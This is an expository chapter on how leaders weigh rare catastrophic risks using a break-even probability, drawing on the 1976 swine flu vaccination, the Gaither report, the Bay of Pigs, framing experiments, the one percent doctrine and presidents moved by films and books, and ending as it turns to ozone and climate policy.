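The plan soon ran into problems. Trials in the spring showed that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fever, so most children would have to wait. Then insurers refused to cover the vaccine, and the manufacturers would not bottle it without insurance. In 1974 a court had upheld an award of $200,000 against one manufacturer for not adequately warning the family of a baby who caught polio. Insurers could not estimate how many lawsuits 200 million doses might produce, and they worried as much about the cost of fighting baseless suits as about the damages.

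Congress was reluctant to rescue insurers and drug companies. But in early August a mysterious illness killed several people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania, and for four days swine flu was a possible cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out, but the scare had already sped up the bill. Under the law that Ford signed on 12 August, anyone injured by the vaccine would claim against the federal government.

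Ford had a chance to reconsider in July, when he asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether any of the assumptions about the disease had changed since March. Cooper said they had not, and that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. But most specialists had been lowering their odds with every month that passed without a case. If Cooper had told Ford 10 percent in March, he would have had to give a lower figure in July. Because the probability had been left unknown, his answer did not have to change.

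Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people with heart disease died after visiting the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes until laboratories had cleared the vaccine. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that usually starts in the legs and is occasionally fatal. More reports followed. By mid-December CDC had signs that the vaccine raised the risk. Because there was no swine flu to justify even a rare injury, Ford agreed to stop the vaccinations on 16 December.

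By then more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, and Congress had appropriated $135 million. Vaccinated people seemed about eleven times as likely as others to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome. The extra risk was small, about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. According to the History News Network's *The First Swine Flu Epidemic*, people who blamed the vaccine for paralysis filed 1,078 lawsuits, 67 of them for wrongful death, though a lawsuit does not establish what caused an injury. That autumn, doctors found only one case of swine flu in a person with no direct link to pigs.

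### The break-even probability for swine flu

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published a cost-benefit study of the programme on 30 September, the day before the first injections. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. Their calculations used a 10 percent chance of an epidemic and costs of 50 cents a person to buy the vaccine and 50 cents to give it. They concluded that offering the vaccine to everyone would not produce the largest net benefit, and that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59 percent accepted.

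These figures give a rough estimate of p*. At a dollar each, vaccinating 213 million Americans costs $213 million. If, for illustration, half the population takes the vaccine and it protects 70 percent of them, the programme averts about 35 percent of a $6 billion loss, or $2.1 billion, and breaks even at a probability of about 10 percent. Only about a fifth of the population actually took the vaccine, which raises p* to about 16 percent even if the cost is the $135 million that Congress appropriated.

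The advisers' private odds of 2 to 20 percent fell on both sides of the break-even probability, p*, so by their own figures some of them should have opposed the plan they endorsed. A repeat of 1918 would have cost far more than $6 billion, which would lower p*, but few of the advisers expected anything so severe. Someone who gave a pandemic a 2 percent chance of happening, and a 2 percent chance of being as deadly as 1918 if it did, put the odds of a repeat at 1 in 2,500.

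### Making the vaccine without giving it

With estimates of the odds so divided, Ford had good reason to commit in stages. He could have ordered the vaccine in March, had the states prepare their clinics, and started the injections only once a trigger was met, meaning a measurable threshold agreed in advance. In *Reflections*, their closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a second outbreak of a given size as the trigger. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that making the vaccine was a kind of insurance, and that the 1976 decision had not separated making it from trying to immunise everybody.

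Whether storing the vaccine would have been better depends on how much the delay would have reduced protection. On the figures above, buying the doses and giving them cost about $107 million each. Storing the doses saves the cost of giving them unless the virus returns, in which case the clinics protect fewer people in time. If the virus has a 10 percent chance of returning, storing is the better choice as long as it still averts more than about 19 percent of the loss, compared with 35 percent without the delay. At a 20 percent chance, it must avert more than about 28 percent. At 2 percent, storing costs less on average than vaccinating everybody, however slow the clinics are. These figures leave out the cases of paralysis, almost all of which storing would have avoided in a year without swine flu.

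Sabin, who had stood beside Ford in March, argued for this policy in June. He proposed brigades of trained volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two. CDC's staff replied that most vaccination programmes would take two to three months and that a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two months. They assumed that clinics would close on Sundays and would have to recruit many of their workers after the alarm. Some sceptical state officials said they could have finished in six weeks to two months. Nobody tested either estimate with a rehearsal in one city, which would have cost little.

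Other governments made smaller commitments on the same evidence. The World Health Organization's experts met in Geneva in April and recommended stockpiling vaccine, among other measures. Britain planned vaccination for high-risk groups, built a small stockpile and had researchers infect volunteers to see how severe the disease was. Such research could have raised or lowered the estimates.

### The case for Sencer

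In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend their part in the programme, which Donald Millar had managed at CDC. They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They put the programme's cost at $137 million, less than $500 million in 2006 dollars, and call this trivial compared with the cost of a pandemic. They point out that the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks and found a rare side effect that only a programme of that size could have revealed. They concede that Ford's public role was a mistake, because it made the programme look political and made it harder to change or stop. They also accept that the decision to start vaccinating on the basis of Fort Dix deserves "serious question and debate".

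Their account is weaker where they recall that CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that someone on the secretary's staff brought it up. Sencer put the 1918 death toll second in the list of facts that opened his memorandum. He may have been more restrained in person, but the memorandum is what reached Ford.

Hindsight may also have affected Neustadt and Fineberg's evidence. The people they interviewed knew that no pandemic had come, and may have remembered having more doubts than they had at the time. The private odds are the most vulnerable part of this evidence. They have some support from 1976, when several of the scientists gave their estimates to Schoenbaum and colleagues, whose study used a figure of 10 percent. Arthur Silverstein, an immunologist who had worked for the Senate's health subcommittee, judged the scientists less harshly than Neustadt and Fineberg did in his 1981 book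 *Pure Politics and Impure Science*.

The strongest point in Sencer's favour is that he faced a real deadline and could not rule out a disaster. This justifies making the vaccine, but the decision to inject it could have waited. Sencer's defence of not waiting depends on the claim that starting vaccination later would have been too late.

### Eisenhower and the Gaither panel

In April 1957, six months before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, Eisenhower's National Security Council commissioned the Gaither Report to find out which measures would best protect civilians in a nuclear attack. More than ninety people took part, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* lists physicists, generals, bankers and a college president among those who led or advised the group. The report is named after the group's first chairman, Rowan Gaither, who fell ill and was replaced by Robert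 Sprague.

The Gaither Report (Security Resources Panel, 1957) went well beyond shelters. It concluded that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. By then Soviet intercontinental missiles might be able to destroy, on the ground, the bombers America relied on to deter an attack. The report proposed $19 billion of measures of the "highest value" over five years, mostly missiles and protection for the bombers. A second group, which it valued somewhat less, would cost another $25 billion and included fallout shelters for the whole country. The defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

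The panel admitted that the United States had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and called for better intelligence. It still concluded that, without immediate action, the risk would be unacceptable.

Eisenhower asked his departments for written comments and brought the report back to the council on 6 and 16 January 1958. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, opened the second meeting with a long speech in favour of shelters. He said that they would cost $22.5 billion, or about $125 a person, and might save 50 million lives. He also urged the United States to get ahead of the Soviet Union, which had started its own shelter programme.

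Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, then told the council that his agency might have overestimated the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union had no fallout shelters as such, and the American embassy in Moscow could see few signs of any programme. His brother John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that shelters would convince the allies that America was withdrawing to protect itself. The budget office showed that the highest-value measures would still leave a surplus over five years, but that adding shelters would produce a deficit of $19 billion. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, supported Hoegh, arguing that deterrence might fail and that survival after a war would depend on protection from radiation.

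Hoegh's case looks overwhelming under the break-even formula. Spending $22.5 billion to save 50 million people comes to $450 a life if war is certain, and $45,000 a life if there is a 1 percent chance of war. His opponents mainly disputed the benefit and the cost of shelters, not the probability of war. Vice President Richard Nixon asked the council to suppose that 40 million Americans would die with shelters and 60 million without, and said the country would be finished either way. In terms of the formula, he was denying that shelters would avert much of the loss that mattered. Foster Dulles was arguing that C, the cost, should include damage to the alliances. Both arguments are open to challenge. For example, 20 million lives are worth saving even in a ruined country. But Eisenhower could see exactly what his advisers disagreed about.

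Because the panel had listed its measures separately, he could decide on them separately.

| | What the panel wanted | Position after January 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| **Intercontinental missiles** | First force of 600 instead of 80 | 130 in the programme, and a report due within weeks on whether to add more |
| **Intermediate-range missiles** | First force of 240 instead of 60 | 120 planned by the end of 1960, and a report due in April on whether to add more |
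| **Bomber bases** | Faster take-off, dispersal and missile defences | Reports due in April on whether to speed up each measure |
| **Fallout shelters** | A nationwide programme | Refused for now, with a committee to propose research and other limited steps by 15 March |

Unlike Roosevelt's uranium committee in 1939, these reports had dates and named the decision that each should inform. Eisenhower eventually spent more on defence. In *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War*, Snead credits the panel's recommendations with increases in spending and in the nuclear arsenal.

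### The missile gap

Eisenhower also had information that most of the panel lacked. Since July 1956, American U-2 aircraft had photographed parts of the Soviet Union, flying too high for Soviet fighters to reach. The pictures had shown far fewer long-range bombers than the US air force feared. Some panel members saw sensitive intelligence, but the flights were so secret that probably few of the ninety knew about them.

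The U-2 photographed only strips of the Soviet Union, so it could not settle the question of missiles, and Eisenhower had to judge from other signs. At the January meeting, Allen Dulles reported that the Soviets had not tested an intercontinental missile since early September. Eisenhower said that, "shooting from the hip", he thought they were having trouble, since in his experience armies test a weapon more often as it nears completion. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that they might be satisfied with the earlier tests. Eisenhower, a former general, found it incredible that any military organization would be content with an existing weapon.

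Within weeks of the panel's first presentation, newspapers had the outline of its secret report. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Attack Defences* relayed the *New York Times*'s account of the shelter plan on 26 November 1957. Ford's aides later feared a leak like this. Eisenhower rejected the shelters despite the leak, and the decision hurt him politically. Democrats accused him of letting the Soviet Union get ahead, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

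The missile gap turned out to favor the United States. American satellites began to return photographs in August 1960 and covered far more ground than the U-2 had. By September 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. The critical period that the panel had forecast for 1959 and 1960 had passed. The panel had better grounds for its worry about American bombers, which could not take off quickly enough to escape a surprise attack. A faster alert made sense however many missiles the Soviet Union had.

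### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that members of a close-knit group can want unanimity so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. His main example was John F. Kennedy's approval of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The symptoms he listed included members censoring their own doubts, an illusion that everybody agrees, pressure on dissenters, and self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome opinions away from the leader.

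Most of these appear in the swine flu case. The advisers did not share their estimates of the odds. When Goldfield criticised the programme on television in April, a senior epidemiologist who agreed with much of what he said told him it was time to close ranks. Sencer, who was chairing, never asked Alexander to expand on his question. Neustadt and Fineberg say that panels of flu specialists, who have known each other for years, tend towards groupthink and over-selling.

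The theory fits the Cabinet Room meeting less well. The people Ford met on 24 March were not a close-knit group. Many were visiting the White House for the first time, and Salk and Sabin were unlikely to protect each other's feelings. Ford had also taken several precautions that Janis recommends, such as bringing in outsiders and asking openly for doubts. The guests kept quiet because they thought the decision had already been made, and several had their own reasons to welcome it. Salk wanted to close what he called the "immunity gap", and Cooper hoped to interest the public in preventive medicine.

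The wording of Ford's question probably did more to hide the experts' disagreement than the mood of the group did. He asked whether they agreed on the plan, and they did. An expert who expected a mild pandemic and another who thought a severe one barely possible could both raise a hand for going ahead. If Ford had asked each of them to write down a probability, or asked whether the injections should wait for a second outbreak, he would have uncovered the disagreement without anyone having to stand up to the president.

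The Gaither panel may have had its own groupthink, since it found no evidence against its view that Soviet intentions were expansionist and built its timetable on assumed Soviet programmes. Eisenhower could leave this uncorrected as long as other groups examined the panel's conclusions.

### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George proposed a system of this kind, which he called multiple advocacy, in the *American Political Science Review* in 1972. Officials with different views argue their cases in front of the leader, who listens as a judge would and then decides. George required that the advocates have roughly comparable expertise, information and influence; that the leader, with a neutral manager, make sure weak or missing positions get a hearing; and that there be enough time for a real argument. He also warned about leaders who are impressed by a consensus without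 finding out how firm it is or how their advisers reached it.

Ford's decision met none of the three conditions. The sceptics in the budget office knew little about influenza, and the scientist who could have helped them was in Seattle. Cavanaugh, who came closest to being a neutral manager, relied on the sponsors for the guest list. The process took nine days. The egg supply can justify rushing the decision on manufacture, but not the other decisions.

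Eisenhower's process met the conditions much better than Ford's. Every department had prepared its own comments, and the CIA could correct Hoegh on a point of fact in the same meeting. Robert Cutler, the president's assistant for national security, ran the discussion, calling on speakers in turn, though he also nudged them towards a conclusion. Ford's experts had never had to defend their premises in this way.

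Two cases cannot prove that the method works. Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and could question a missile estimate himself, while Ford, a lawyer, could hardly question a virologist's judgment. Eisenhower could postpone shelters for another study, but Ford could not postpone securing eggs for vaccine production. Eisenhower also disliked large budgets, so a divided council left him free to do what he already preferred. If Soviet missiles had appeared in 1959, historians might now say that he delayed for ten weeks and then, at the January meeting, asked for more reports.

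Multiple advocacy also takes time and tempts officials to speak for their departments. Predictably, John Foster Dulles talked about allies and the budget office about deficits. It needs several agencies with their own experts, which a government may lack on an obscure scientific subject. Many governments rely instead on committees that settle their differences first and send ministers an agreed view, as Britain's scientific advisory group did on Covid-19 in 2020.

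For a leader without time or rival experts, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking the advisers what evidence would make them change course, and to what. They draw this from Alexander's question at the meeting of 10 March, though they would first have preferred experts to state probabilities. Sencer and Cooper, however, were proud of having refused to give Mathews and Ford a number, and many of the doctors thought it unprofessional to put a figure on a personal judgement. Alexander's question brings out the same assumptions without requiring a number.

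Even when advisers have specific questions to answer, someone has to insist that they work through them. In January 1978 Califano gave his own flu advisers a list of such questions, and the chairman arranged his report to match it. But nobody at the meeting made the members go through the questions one by one and say where they disagreed.

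## How wording, numbers and stories change the decision

To apply the break-even formula, a leader needs a cost, a loss and a probability. Advisers mostly supply words rather than numbers, and the wording can become more definite as it passes up to the leader, as it did with swine flu in 1976. Psychologists have measured how much such changes in wording can affect a choice, and some researchers have run the experiments on politicians and officials.

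### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200. The other had a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first programme. Tversky and Kahneman told a second group that 400 people would die under the first programme, which means the same thing, and most of this group preferred the gamble.

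Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, put this problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. According to their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41 percent of the politicians chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 80 percent when they read about deaths, compared with 36 and 71 percent of 1,557 citizens. The wording affected the politicians at least as much as the citizens, though among the 29 Israeli members the effect was small enough to be chance. Making the politicians feel more accountable for the choice had no clear effect.

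In a second test, 382 members considered whether to extend a failing loan programme. The government had invested $500 million, some of which had not come back, and officials wanted another $100 million to recover the rest. The extension was supported by 84 percent of the politicians and 71 percent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues read this as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep spending because of money already lost. That reading is doubtful because the officials in the story projected that the programme would recover both the extra $100 million and the missing money, which gave anyone who believed them a good reason to vote yes. The politicians were also no more likely to support the extension when the earlier loss was $200 million than when it was $50 million. The result may show mainly that politicians trust a department's projections.

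Two other studies found politicians a little less susceptible than students. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2016) gave Dutch members of parliament hypothetical political dilemmas and choices with real money at stake. The members departed from the standard theory of rational choice in the same direction as other people, but by somewhat less. *How politicians make decisions under risk* reports a similar result from another group of politicians. *In 'A League of Their Own?'*, by Vis and Stolwijk, summarises a meta-analysis in which the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both elites and the public and found little difference in how the two groups responded. None of these experiments involved a head of government, but they give no reason to expect one to be immune.

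It is harder to say which way wording pushes a leader who faces a rare disaster. Refusing to pay the certain cost of a precaution is a gamble that nothing will happen, so wording that dwells on the cost should encourage the gamble. But the disease problem used a one in three chance, which makes it a poor guide to a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's general account of such choices, holds that people give very small probabilities too much weight, which is why they buy insurance. That would push a leader towards the precaution, though Linde and Vis's Dutch members of parliament overweighted small odds less than the students did.

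### Words for probabilities

Intelligence agencies often avoid numbers on purpose. A 2007 American estimate on Iraq explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether officials trust numbers too much. Their 407 participants were students at two American military colleges, most of them officers at or near the rank of colonel. In one scenario, Islamic State was holding three American aid workers in Syria and special forces had rehearsed a rescue. Half the participants read the chances in words and half as percentages.

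| | In words | As a percentage | What people usually take the words to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The hostages are in the compound** | Likely | 65 | 69 |
| **If so, the soldiers bring them out alive** | Very likely | 80 | 85 |
| **American soldiers are hurt or killed** | Even chance | 50 | 50 |
| **Civilians are hurt or killed** | Unlikely | 35 | 16 |

The numbers made officials more cautious. At one college, 199 officials saw only this version of the story. On a seven-point scale, average support for the raid was 5.33 among those who read words and 4.52 among those who read numbers. Support for waiting for more information was 3.14 among those who read words and 4.11 among those who read numbers. At the other college, 208 officials also read about a drone strike and about military aid, in versions with better and worse odds. There, numbers made almost no difference on average across everything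 they read (0.10 points), and the only clear effect was on this same version of the rescue.

The last column, which Friedman and colleagues took from an earlier review of how people interpret such words, suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result. Someone who reads that civilian deaths are "unlikely" probably imagines a chance of about one in six, while the officials who read numbers saw a chance of more than one in three. Those officials may have been more cautious because the risk they read about was higher. This weakens the claim that numbers themselves make people careful. It also illustrates the best argument for using them, which is that people who read only words can misjudge the risk without knowing it.

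Having to give numbers made officials' estimates somewhat worse. In a second experiment, the 208 officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who had to answer in percentages scored 14 percent worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave extreme answers such as 0 or 100 percent too often. The difference was not significant among the better half of the estimators. Training may reduce the problem. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

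A compromise is to keep the words but define them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lists of definitions from what people already took the words to mean. Readers understood these lists better than the official ones used by American and British intelligence and the UN's climate panel.

Even a well-defined list of probability phrases may be too coarse for rare catastrophes. On the seven-phrase scale that Friedman and colleagues used, "remote" covers everything from 0 to 14 percent. A leader who is told that the danger is remote learns almost nothing about whether to fund the 10 billion measure from the opening section, which breaks even at 2 percent. "Remote" includes both 0.1 percent, where the measure would waste money, and 10 percent, where it would be well worth its cost.

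### "A fair chance"

Before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, the CIA trained about a thousand Cuban exiles to land and start the overthrow of Fidel Castro. John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to assess the plan, and on 3 February they reported that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

David Gray, who drafted the Joint Chiefs' report on the Bay of Pigs plan, later said he had meant the phrase "fair chance" as a warning, and that the Chiefs put the odds of success at about three in ten. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how the plan's supporters quoted the phrase in its favour. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, thought the plan should have worked. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed it, and later complained that they "had just sat there nodding".

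Gray gave his figure to the historian Peter Wyden in 1977, sixteen years after the invasion failed, when he had reason to remember being doubtful. The 1961 *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, published by the U.S. State Department, supports him only in part. The Chiefs gave a "favorable assessment" of the landing itself, but called the supply arrangements "marginal at best". They wrote that ultimate success would need a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that without either the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead.

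Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, answered questions about the decision within three weeks of the invasion, much sooner than Gray did. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, he put the chance of uprisings at "four or five out of ten". If, for illustration, the landing itself had a 70 percent chance and success needed both the landing and an uprising, the chance of both was about 30 percent, which is Gray's figure. If the Chiefs had written down the two numbers in February, anybody in the room could have done this calculation.

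But a number might not have stopped the invasion. McNamara already considered the plan marginal and still wanted to go ahead. He thought the United States would never have another chance to remove Castro without using American troops, and that bringing the exiles home would look like a refusal to help others fight communism. The Chiefs had assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, which Kennedy's government then moved to the Bay of Pigs to help hide the American role. Gray's superior, General Earle Wheeler, said the staff had considered the new plan for no more than 48 hours. The "fair chance" that people kept quoting was for the plan Kennedy had dropped, and a percentage would have gone out of date in the same way.

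Fifty years later Barack Obama did ask for numbers, when the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the probability at 95 percent, the agency's deputy director at 60, and a team assigned to be sceptical at 30 or 40. Obama said that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman writes that the officials struggled to see what their estimates meant or how to use them. Under the break-even formula, Obama needed to ask what probability would justify the raid. If 25 percent was enough, every adviser's estimate supported it. If he needed 50, the sceptics' estimate was too low, and he could have asked them what they knew that the others did not.

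### Fear and the one percent doctrine

Sometimes people know the probability and ignore it. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes how strong emotion makes people focus on the bad outcome and forget how unlikely it is. His evidence includes an experiment by psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The typical answer was $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, people would pay $7 when the chance was 1 percent and only $10 when it was 99 percent.

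Fear fixes attention on the loss, L, and the probability, p, hardly enters the decision. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) add in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that frightened people exaggerate e, how much a precaution will help. Both errors lead to spending too much. But fear can also correct the opposite error. Sunstein points out in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people who have been ignoring a real danger are more likely to protect themselves once somebody reminds them of a case that went badly.

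In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind attributes an extreme version of probability neglect to Dick Cheney, George W. Bush's vice president. Suskind describes a November 2001 briefing about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met bin Laden. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a one percent chance that they were helping al Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". The book came out almost five years later and is based largely on interviews, so the quotation is weaker evidence than a record written that day.

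Cheney's rule of treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty fails the break-even test. At 1 percent, the 10 billion measure saves an average of 5 billion, so it is not worth buying, but a government that follows the rule believes it is saving 500 billion. Cheney's supporters could answer that a nuclear explosion in New York would cost far more than 1,000 billion, and that finding out what two scientists had told bin Laden was cheap. A 1 percent chance easily justifies a cheap inquiry, but that argument does not carry over to a war or a mass vaccination, where the cost is high.

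The following year Bush had to decide about smallpox vaccination. Smallpox had killed nobody since 1978, and the only declared stocks of the virus were in the United States and Russia, but officials feared Iraq or terrorists might have some. On 13 December 2002 he announced that about half a million military personnel would receive the vaccine. He asked a similar number of civilian health workers to volunteer for it, with up to 10 million health and emergency workers to follow. He said the government had no information that an attack was imminent, and he did not recommend the vaccine for the general public.

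Later accounts describe Cheney as wanting to vaccinate far more people. If so, Bush did not act as if a smallpox attack were certain, which would have meant vaccinating everybody. He chose something closer to what his health advisers recommended. The government's outside vaccine advisers had proposed vaccinating a much smaller group in June, then raised their figure to about half a million hospital workers in October.

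The threshold probability p* could be estimated. In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, Bozzette and colleagues (2003) compared the deaths the vaccine would cause with the deaths it would prevent. They found that vaccinating health workers in advance would save lives on balance if the chance of a large release at an airport was above 0.2 percent, or if the chance of a release in a single building was above 22 percent. Vaccinating the whole public would save lives on balance only if attacks on a national scale were highly probable. A 1 percent chance would therefore have justified vaccinating health workers against the airport attack but not the building attack. The one percent doctrine's test, whether a smallpox attack was possible at all, could not settle whether to vaccinate them.

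The military part of the programme went roughly as planned, but fewer than 40,000 civilians volunteered. Many hospitals declined to take part, the first vaccinations began before Congress had agreed on compensation for injuries, and in March 2003 doctors reported heart inflammation among those vaccinated. Investigators found no smallpox in Iraq after the invasion. The civilian programme responded to a false alarm but did little harm, mainly because health workers judged the risk for themselves.

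### Reagan's films

A vivid story can make an event seem more probable as well as more frightening, because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it. Vis and Stolwijk tested this on Dutch local politicians. Some estimated the chance that their town would make the front pages of the national newspapers in the next year, and others the chance that it would do so because of a terrorist attack. The second cannot be more likely than the first, since an attack is only one way of making the front pages. Yet in two of the three tests they took, the politicians made this kind of error, judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

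Presidents have often cited a film or book as a reason for worry, and Joe Biden's staff said that a "Mission: Impossible" film was a reason he worried about AI. The best documented cases involve Ronald Reagan. On 4 June 1983 he watched "WarGames" at Camp David. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer that controls American nuclear missiles and almost starts a war. A few days later Reagan told members of Congress the plot and asked John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether it could happen. Kaplan (2016), in *Dark Territory*, reports that Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security.

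There is better evidence for Reagan's question than for Vessey's answer, since Reagan asked it in front of members of Congress and reporters soon heard about it. The film prompted him to ask, but he acted only after officials had spent fifteen months on a review. Specialists already knew of the danger. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned the government in 1967 that outsiders could break into shared computers, and the film's writers had consulted him. So the film seems to have changed when the government acted. It may also have affected the content of the directive, because the directive gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian computers, and Congress took much of that role away in 1987.

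The evidence on "The Day After" is better still, because Reagan kept a diary. On 10 October 1983, more than a month before its broadcast, he watched the television film, which shows the destruction of Lawrence, Kansas, in a nuclear war. He wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed", and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Both aims were already his policy. Three days after the broadcast, the first American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany, as he had planned.

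Later versions of the story give the film a larger role. Reagan supposedly sent its director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying the film had played a part in his later arms talks with the Soviet Union, but Meyer has said the telegram is a myth. The 1987 treaty that abolished medium-range missiles followed a proposal Reagan had made in November 1981, and he had said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won. The agreement became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev took office as Soviet leader in 1985. Reagan's diary shows the film moved him, and he may have pursued the talks more eagerly because of it, but he did nothing in the following months that departed from what he had already decided.

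### Clinton's novel and Bush's history book

Around the beginning of 1998, Bill Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, in which a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. Reporters at the *New York Times* wrote that year that the novel had alarmed Clinton and that he had asked officials whether it was realistic. They later told the story in the book *Germs* (2001). On 10 April he and several cabinet members met a group of scientists and emergency planners. In May he announced a plan against biological attack, and in June he asked Congress for about $300 million more, part of it for a national stockpile of medicines.

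The government was already working on the threat. A Japanese sect had killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, Congress had paid for training in American cities in 1996, and the Pentagon had announced in December 1997 that it would vaccinate all troops against anthrax. The civilian stockpile is the part most plausibly due to the novel, because Clinton took the question to outside scientists, who recommended one. It proved useful in 2001, when somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and senators and thousands of people needed antibiotics. That does not show that the novel was a good guide to the risk, because its engineered virus has never appeared and the medicines helped against a much older threat.

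In the summer of 2005 George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. His homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, told ABC News in 2020 that he came back from his holiday, told her to read it, and said that such a pandemic "happens every 100 years" and the country needed a strategy. She was speaking fifteen years later, in the first weeks of Covid-19, when the story made Bush look far-sighted. But the White House included the book in his holiday reading in August 2005, and on 4 October he told reporters he had read it to understand the decisions he might face.

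On 1 November Bush presented a national strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. The largest item, $2.8 billion, was for growing vaccine in cell cultures instead of eggs. Reliance on eggs had slowed vaccine production and rushed Ford's decision. Another $1.2 billion would buy vaccine against bird flu for 20 million people, and $1 billion would buy antiviral drugs. Congress gave him about $6 billion over the next year.

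Bird flu would probably have led to a plan even without Barry's book. The virus had infected about 120 people in Asia by then and killed about half of them. The health department had published a draft plan in 2004, and in September 2005 the Senate had voted on its own initiative for almost $4 billion. Hurricane Katrina had also just shown what happens when a government is unprepared. The book probably made the request larger and earlier, and gave the president a personal interest in a subject usually left to the health department.

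Bush, unlike Reagan and Clinton, had a story, the 1918 pandemic, that could be used to estimate how often such a disaster happens. If a pandemic like that one comes once a century, the chance of one in the next ten years is about 10 percent. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in December 2005 that one would cost about 5 percent of a year's national output, or some $650 billion. On those figures, Bush's $7.1 billion plan was worth the money if it averted about 11 percent of the loss, without counting deaths. Sencer had also relied on 1918 when he wrote to Ford, but Bush's plan paid mostly for factories, stockpiles and monitoring, and left the decision to vaccinate the public until a pandemic began.

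## What a remedy costs: ozone and climate under Reagan, Thatcher and Bush

The break-even probability depends on the price of the remedy as well as the size of the disaster. Two warnings about the atmosphere, given to the same governments within a few years of each other, show how much the price can matter. Chemists warned that common industrial gases would thin the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Climate scientists warned that carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas would heat the planet. Both groups relied on models of harm decades away, and both had qualified critics. Ronald Reagan's government pushed for a treaty that halved the use of the ozone-destroying gases. Margaret Thatcher's government first resisted that treaty, then helped turn it into a ban. George H. W. Bush, who succeeded Reagan in 1989, also supported the ban, but he accepted a climate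 treaty only without binding targets.

### What scientists knew in 1987

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they do not burn, poison people or react easily with other substances. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer. The gases last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

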